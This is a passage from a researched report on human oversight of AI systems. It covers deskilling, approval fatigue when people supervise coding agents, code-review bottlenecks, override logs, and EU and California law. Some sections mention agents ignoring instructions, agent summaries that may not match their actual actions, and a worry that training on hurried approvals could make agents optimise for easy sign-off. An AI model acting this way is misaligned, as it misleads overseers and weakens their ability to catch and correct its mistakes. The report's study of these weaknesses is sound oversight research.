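If the organisation can identify the riskiest 30 cases, careful checks become more attractive. But it should disclose that nobody has reviewed the other 60. Software teams face the same choice when AI agents write code faster than people can read it.

### When experienced people lose practice

The clearest warning about deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI to help detect polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

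Before the clinics had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when they worked without it. The 95% interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study is observational and has no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI over the same months, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may instead have searched less actively because they were used to the AI pointing things out. That would be a problem of attention, which is probably easier to reverse than a lost ability.

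The result still matters to any clinic whose AI might fail or become unavailable, but a similar decline would be hard to monitor for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size, a clinic would need about 800 examinations before and 800 after. A single doctor might take years to do that many without AI. Test cases with known answers would give a faster, though more artificial, measure.

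### When beginners never acquire the skill

People who learn a job with AI may never develop the skills they need to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

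The gap was widest on debugging questions, which is worrying because reviewers of AI-written code have to find faults. Developers who used the AI to understand the material did better than those who left the coding to it. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

A second paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI. When they lost access after only about 10 minutes of use, they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had never had it. An effect that appears so quickly probably has more to do with effort and expectations than with lost knowledge. Neither paper followed people through months of ordinary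 work, so they don't show whether these gaps grow or fade.

### What workers report about their own thinking

In the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), 319 knowledge workers described 936 times they had used generative AI. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task. They also described shifting from doing tasks to overseeing them, and putting more of their effort into checking and adapting what the AI produced.

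The survey relied on people's own accounts and didn't test their skills or the quality of their work. Someone who has stopped thinking critically may not notice. The results are also correlations, so they don't show that trusting the AI caused people to think less. People may have trusted it most on easy tasks that needed little thought, although the analysis accounted for some differences between tasks.

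The workers said they didn't think critically because they lacked time, didn't see checking as part of their job, or had difficulty improving the AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects. A manager can address the first two problems by allowing time for review and making it an explicit part of the job. The third is harder to address because people who don't know the subject need training before they can review the answers usefully.

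### Practising without AI and learning from disagreements

The most direct way to preserve a skill is to keep using it. An organisation could have people handle a random sample of cases without AI every week. The sample should include difficult cases, since practising only on easy ones would preserve little of the skill. Withholding the AI raises an ethical problem if it would have helped a patient or customer. In many jobs, people can avoid this by recording their own answer before consulting the AI. That doesn't work when the AI assists during the task, as in colonoscopy, but doctors could practise on recorded examinations.

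Regular unaided work is a sensible precaution, but none of the studies described here tested whether it prevents the decline seen in Poland or showed how often people would need to practise. An organisation with several similar teams could try different schedules and compare how well people perform without AI after six months.

Training on disagreements has slightly more support. People review past cases in which they and the AI gave different answers and the correct answer is now known. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, the person was right in 12 of the 29 disagreements and the AI in 17. Someone who studied only the AI's mistakes would learn to distrust it, while studying both kinds of disagreement could teach them when to switch to the AI's answer. The training set should also include a few cases that both got wrong, because a log of disagreements doesn't contain them.

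The evidence for this kind of training is indirect. The tentative finding mentioned earlier, that human-AI combinations did better in studies with feedback, suggests people can learn when to rely on AI, but those studies didn't test this training. What reviewers learn may also go out of date when the organisation changes its AI model, because a new model can make different mistakes.

The experiment with software developers suggests a training sequence for beginners that a company could test. New staff would first do the work without AI, then use AI to explain things they don't understand, and begin approving AI output only after they can find planted errors on their own. This would slow training, but a company that gives all its beginner-level work to AI will eventually have to hire experienced reviewers from outside.

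## Supervising AI agents that carry out long tasks

An AI agent acts on its own answers, whereas the AI systems discussed so far mostly leave that to a person. An agent asked to remove duplicate records from a company's customer database might choose a rule for spotting duplicates, write and run a program that applies it, delete the extra records and email the customers concerned. Each step involves small decisions that a person may never see. Agents can also delegate hours of work to other agents, according to *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

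The supervisor has little time for each decision. Anthropic writes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission so often that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. An agent's work can also take longer to check than to produce. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, quote a developer who needed quite a while to understand code an agent had written before they could make a very small change, such as a different font size.

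Long tasks also make rare errors matter more. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and never corrects its own mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, about 87% of tasks with 200 steps will contain at least one. Yet someone who approves the steps one at a time will come across a mistake in only about one step in 100, and people often miss errors that rare.

### Where a person can step in

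The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that its abilities don't make any one level inevitable. In practice, they do this by choosing the points at which a person can step in. The table applies six such points to the customer database.

| Point | What a person can catch | What a person can't catch |
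|---|---|---|
| The brief | A missing rule, such as never merging records with different birth dates | Problems nobody foresaw |
| The plan | A bad method, such as matching records by name and postcode alone | Departures from the plan and mistakes in carrying it out |
| Each action | A plainly dangerous command | Harm that builds up over many commands that look harmless |
| Irreversible actions | A mass deletion or a wrong email, before it happens | Earlier mistakes that make the action look justified |
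| The finished work | Wrongly merged records | Harm the agent has already done, and faults that take too long to find |
| A later sample | How often the agent merges the wrong records | Most of the individual mistakes |

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents have also improved considerably since then. For both reasons, the interviews are better evidence of the difficulties people face than of how common those difficulties are now.

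Some of the developers wrote detailed standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete, while others relied on the default settings. A good rule in the instructions doesn't depend on anyone staying alert later, but an agent may not follow it. One developer said that agents sometimes obey instructions and sometimes go off on a tangent.

Plans are usually short enough to read in full and easier to change than finished work. Several developers drafted plans with the agent and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. But they also tended to assume the plan accurately described what the agent went on to do. Someone who approves a plan to match records by name and birth date hasn't checked what the program does when the birth date is missing. Asking people to examine a plan's assumptions might help, though the experiment on this by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues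 was inconclusive.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Some found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. A person who checks steps one at a time can also miss conflicts between them. One developer described agents making an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later, which left a "hodgepodge", even though each decision might have looked reasonable to a person approving it.

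When agents ask for approval only before irreversible actions, supervisors can save their attention for mistakes that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional account, describes an engineer who usually runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when he needs to. But when an agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he looks at each review himself. Limiting approval to irreversible actions depends on a good list of them, which would include emailing a customer to say their account is closed, but not deleting a record that the company can restore from a backup.

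The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although tests cover only the cases their writer thought of. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. If a full review takes 30 minutes and the agent needs three rounds of correction, the reviewer spends two hours on four reviews, however fast the agent works.

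### How often people refuse permission

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

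Most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the 97% figure doesn't show that users are careless. Users may also reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because they found a mistake. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with an occasional plan than with a stream of small requests.

In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

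The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start, and if so, fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic published these results to justify a new default, in which an automated check replaces most permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly.

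Many users no longer approve each action. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. A company that measures its supervision by counting recorded approvals would learn nothing about those sessions.

### From approving steps to interrupting

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News reports that the share exceeds 40% among users who have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. In a summary reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Anthropic interprets this as a shift from reviewing each action to intervening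 only when needed.

More interruptions could plausibly reflect closer supervision, but they don't necessarily. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing permission, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it. The figures also don't show how many interruptions came in time to prevent a mistake. And people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

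Anthropic offers another partial explanation in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026). The default settings required manual approval, so some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it.

The same study found that Claude Code's longest stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. A person who intervenes only when needed has to notice when that is, which is difficult if nobody is watching during a 45-minute run.

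Some companies use a second agent to decide when a person should step in. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the technology services company Cognizant, describes two arrangements. In the first, a person must sign off on an agent's transactions where the law, regulations or ethics call for it. In the second, agents decide on their own, but another agent can call in a person, for example when a transaction is out of scope. Cognizant is using the second arrangement more as its trust grows. It should reduce routine approvals, but a mistake that neither agent detects will not reach a person.

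### How agent design can weaken oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. It is a position paper based on existing research, not a new experiment.

Their argument starts with the conflict between the user's two jobs, finishing a task and guarding against harm. Approving a request is the quickest way to get on with the task. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. Designers tend to organise this material around the agent's processing, so it can be practically impossible to answer a simple question such as why the agent changed its plan.

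As the user does less of the work over time, they lose skill and a sense of what is going on. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Bainbridge (1983) called the irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

They also suggest that training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals could lead agents to produce more of it, which would make careful review even less likely.

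Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people approve requests without reading them carefully. The evidence for lost skill is weaker, since some of it comes from users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the training loop could happen but don't show that it has.

Many of their proposals apply measures already used in other kinds of review, including provisional answers, planted errors, breaks and rotation. Others are specific to agents. Developers could let an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the changes, so that the user judges related actions together. Software could check properties that need no judgement. An organisation could also compare an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, because the two may differ.

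Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves the work not benefit from its approval, and that managers drop output targets that discourage careful checking. Managers could monitor whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether reviewers stop asking for information as the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game any measure that becomes a target.

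Breaks, separate roles and planted errors still work when reviewers don't realise their judgement has slipped. But Mitchell and colleagues didn't test their measures together or estimate how much time they would take.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Anthropic's usage figures suggest that people do adapt, but do not show whether they become better supervisors. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people need attention and skill to use them, and that no display can make up for an exhausting schedule.

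### When output doubles

Even attentive reviewers can run out of time. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

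Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for company-wide changes, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase. This estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

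| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

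As the load grew, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, and reviewers didn't seem to neglect AI-written changes in particular. After the target was set, these changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same developer, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

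Merge rates stayed roughly flat, and so did the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. Merge rates could hold steady despite worse code if reviewers became more lenient, and developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so other firms might not see the same gain in output.

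When the number of changes grows faster than reviewing time, reviewers have less time for each change. Suppose a team has 600 minutes a day to review 40 changes, or 15 minutes for each. If the number of changes rose to 84, about the same proportional increase as in changes per developer at this company, the team would have about seven minutes for each. If the team instead grew as the company did, with 1.5 times the reviewers and 3.1 times the changes, it would have 900 minutes for 124 changes, which is again about seven minutes each.

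The company's median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Reviewing 35 lines in 15 minutes allows about 26 seconds a line, while reviewing 61 lines in seven minutes allows about seven seconds. Spending 15 minutes on each of 84 changes would take a team 1,260 minutes a day, and keeping the same time per line would take even longer.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

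*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so the fleets probably don't explain all of the difference from other developers.

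Reviewers don't always look hardest at the contributors who might need the most scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI.

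### Checking a sample of finished work

A team that can't review everything may check a random sample instead. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 reports a month and 1% of them are faulty. A reviewer checks 10% of the reports and detects 80% of the faulty ones in that sample. On average, the sample contains one of the month's roughly 10 faulty reports, so the reviewer catches 0.8 and the other 9.2 go unnoticed. If the agent has already sent the reports out, even the faults that the reviewer catches may have done harm.

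Sampling estimates the quality of the agent's work but does not prevent harm. One month's sample gives only a rough estimate. The reviewer would find no faults in about 45% of months, even though the agent's work was no better in those months. A clean sample of 100 reports is consistent with a true fault rate of up to about 3.7%. After 10 months, the reviewer would have found about eight faults, which would put the rate between 0.4% and 2%. This is precise enough to reveal a large deterioration but not a small one.

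Finding a fault in a sample can prevent later harm if the team traces its cause. If one wrong exchange rate caused faults in 10 reports, for example, a reviewer who found one of them could search for that rate and find the other nine. Outputs that could do serious damage still need a check before they take effect. The team could check all of these and sample the rest at random, so that neither the agent nor its user influences which ones a reviewer sees.

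### How two AI companies divide their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI agents heavily in their own research, and both said in September 2026 that people still direct that research. All the figures below are self-reported.

According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close human direction. Anthropic says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

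According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these figures on internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

The label "leads" doesn't show how closely people supervise. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of their work each week for further automated review and passes about 50 cases to people, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. The employees who assign the tasks also supervise the agents, but the published figures don't show how much of the work they read.

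OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. High-level planning accounts for very little of what OpenAI's agents write. The company also reports that people used their authority to pause part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

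By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. At that ratio, researchers who did nothing but watch agents one at a time would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people are comfortable using many agents while most use them more sparingly, so the heaviest users presumably have much less than 19 minutes.

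OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure comes closer to measuring people's real authority than a statement about who decides does, because it counts tasks in which someone stepped in. If the share falls, the agents may need less help, or the researchers may be paying less attention. OpenAI could tell these apart by having people independently check a sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened.

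## Who may overrule the AI and who answers for the result

Counting how often people overrule the AI shows that they use their authority, but not whether they use it well. An organisation also needs to know how often they were right to overrule it, and whether anything kept them from doing so when they should have.

### What a working right to overrule needs

A loan officer may have formal authority to reject an AI's recommendation but be unable to use that authority well. To do better than the AI, she usually needs information it lacks, such as a letter confirming that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. She also needs time to read the letter and enough training to judge how much it matters. If the bank blames her for mistakes only when she went against the AI, agreeing will always be safer. And if the bank doesn't record what the AI recommended, what she decided and why,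 nobody will find out whether her judgement helps.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article about US public agencies, Spatola (2026) argues that officials' right to override AI is often only formal, because time pressure and productivity targets make it sensible for them to defer to it. Oversight then risks becoming "procedural theater".

Research on American bail judges suggests that concern about blame also affects whether people follow an algorithm's recommendation. These judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%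 in marginal cases. According to Albright, one explanation that fits the results is that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake.

Public scrutiny before an election can make judges follow an algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

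### Reading an override log

An override log lists what the AI recommended and what the person decided in each case. The share of overrides is hard to interpret without knowing the outcomes. Suppose a reviewer correctly overrules the AI in two of 1,000 cases. The log would be the same whether the AI made three mistakes, in which case the reviewer caught most of them, or 50, in which case the reviewer missed 48 and may have barely checked the AI's work.

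The table adds outcomes for two invented reviewers. Each handles 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is wrong in 100 of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, and it was right | 860 | 890 |
| Accepted the AI's answer, and it was wrong | 70 | 40 |
| Overruled the AI when it was right | 40 | 10 |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 30 | 60 |
| Override rate | 7% | 7% |
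| Share of overrides that were right | 43% | 86% |
| Final decisions that were right | 890 | 950 |

The AI alone would have been right 900 times, so A's overrides do slightly more harm than good, while B's prevent half of the mistakes. Whether A's overrides are worthwhile also depends on the costs. If *p* is the share of overrides that are right, and *Cₒ* and *Cᵤ* are again the costs of accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one, overriding pays when

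*p* > *Cᵤ* / (*Cₒ* + *Cᵤ*).

*p* has to exceed 50% if the two mistakes cost the same, but only 20% if accepting a wrong answer costs four times as much. In the second case, A's overrides are useful. The bank should also allow for chance, because with only 70 overrides, A's true rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 55%.

Outcomes are often missing for one kind of decision, as they are for rejected loan applicants. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so a judge who overrules a recommendation to release someone never learns whether the override was a mistake. An organisation that scored overrides only on the outcomes it could see would be judging a biased sample of overrides.

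An organisation can assign cases to reviewers at random, so that differences in their results reflect their decisions more than their caseloads. It can also have someone check a random sample of the cases where reviewers accepted the AI's answer, without seeing that answer, because the most harmful mistakes may be among them. And it can ask reviewers to record whether they overruled the AI because they knew something it didn't or because they weighed the same facts differently. If only the first kind of override improves results, the organisation can encourage that kind.

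### Overrides in hiring, retail and the courts

Most studies of real overrides involve older prediction tools, much simpler than current AI systems. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm graded applicants green, yellow or red, but recruiters could hire whomever they preferred. Turnover had been a serious problem in these jobs, where the median worker stayed only 99 days. Workers hired after a workplace adopted the test stayed about 25% longer.

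The researchers counted an exception when a recruiter hired a lower-graded applicant while a higher-graded one went unhired. Recruiters made, on average, 22% of the exceptions they could have made, and those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. By these estimates, workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose recruiters rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose recruiters often did (the 90th percentile).

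Among the quarter of hires for whom the researchers had output data, they found no evidence that exceptions raised output, as they might have if recruiters were giving up some loyalty to get faster workers. The researchers also followed applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but hired in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The green applicants stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

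The firms didn't vary recruiters' discretion at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The finding held among groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool at a car parts retailer. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. They reduced it for mature and declining products. New products have a short sales history, so the merchants may well have known things about them that were missing from the tool's data.

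*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, handles the problem of missing outcomes most carefully. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct even if she chooses well, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release.

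The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released people much like those whom stricter judges detained. The researchers used the behaviour of the people released to estimate the missing outcomes.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. Better and worse judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so no one could have told these judges apart using the override log alone.

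The better and worse judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. This evidence on causes is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that extra information helps only people who can tell which of it matters.

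### Blocking overrides at random

The online fashion retailer Zalando tested overrides more directly. An algorithm sets its discounts separately for each country, and managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor clothing, can lower the price further. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company blocked some of these overrides at random. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Zalando.

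Before the first experiment, the company ranked overrides by comparing the profit margins it expected at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. It then tested blocking only the bottom half, on about 33,000 products, and this increased profit. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides regardless of their ranking. On products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by about 38%, with no significant change in profit. But blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit.

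Managers knew about new trends that the algorithm's data might not yet show, but they set the same discount in every country, which ignored differences in local demand. The ranking appears to identify the overrides in which the benefit of the managers' knowledge outweighed the loss from using a uniform discount. Each experiment lasted only about two weeks, so neither shows whether the higher prices left Zalando with more unsold clothes at the end of the season.

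### A banker with the final say

Human involvement can also change how people respond to a decision. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. In September 2021, 27 bankers each reviewed 10 loans from a set of 24. They advised for or against investing, saw the AI's risk rating, and then gave their final advice, which differed from the AI's 30% of the time.

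The bankers' final advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that giving bankers the final say didn't lower quality. But they weren't mainly testing accuracy, and with only 24 loans they could easily have missed a real drop.

That autumn, the researchers offered 10 of the loans to customers visiting two branches and analysed the choices of 130 customers. Each customer had €100 of the researchers' money to invest in each loan and decided once before and once after receiving advice. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the banker-and-AI advice but believed it came from a banker alone.

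Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans for which both sources gave the same advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without. Across all loans, the difference was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 for safer ones, though the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

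Customers who thought a banker had worked alone followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, so customers don't seem to have valued the combination of banker and AI for its accuracy. In an online follow-up, all 87 participants received the same advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time. Again, those who thought a banker was involved followed it more, which Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to emotional trust.

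The bank's customers benefited from this trust because seven of the ten recommendations were right. With bad advice, the same trust would have cost them money. A bank could also exploit it to make its AI more persuasive by adding a banker who signs without checking, so customers' confidence is no evidence that anyone is overseeing the AI well.

### When discretion adds value

People are most likely to improve on an AI's decisions when they have relevant information the AI lacks and can distinguish it from irrelevant detail. A merchant with a new product or a judge who understands a defendant's mental health may be in this position, but a recruiter filling a routine job after a short interview is less likely to be. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' impressions may be more valuable in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

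An organisation can give some people more discretion than others. In the invented example, ending reviewer A's overrides would add 10 correct decisions per 1,000 cases, whereas giving A's cases to reviewer B would add 60. The organisation could also rank proposed overrides, as Zalando did, then accept the promising ones and ask a second person about the rest. Blocking the rest outright would be riskier where a rare but correct objection could prevent serious harm.

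Such rules need regular review, because the value of a reviewer's overrides depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a new model is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, while B still catches 60% of its errors and still disputes about one in 90 of its correct answers. B would now correct six mistakes and add 11. These overrides would do more harm than good unless accepting a wrong answer is nearly twice as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

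### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the law classifies as high-risk, including many used for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

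These provisions cover much of what people need to exercise a right to overrule the AI. But they don't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and people who know about automation bias may still fail to resist it.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This protects against one careless reviewer, but both reviewers may know which person the system named, so their judgements may not be independent. There are exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

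None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

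Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a lender a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore couldn't avoid Article 22 just because the lender formally made the decision.

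California took a similar approach to firing and discipline in a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", which will probably lead to litigation.

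The employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI that flags an employee as chronically absent when the employee is on protected leave. An employer that relied primarily on the system must also tell the employee so in writing and name a contact, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains.

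An earlier version would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Corroboration is a weaker check, because a reviewer looking for evidence to support a dismissal can easily overlook evidence against it. An employer could exceed the legal minimum by having the reviewer examine the file before seeing the AI's recommendation.

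### Whether oversight duties do more harm than good

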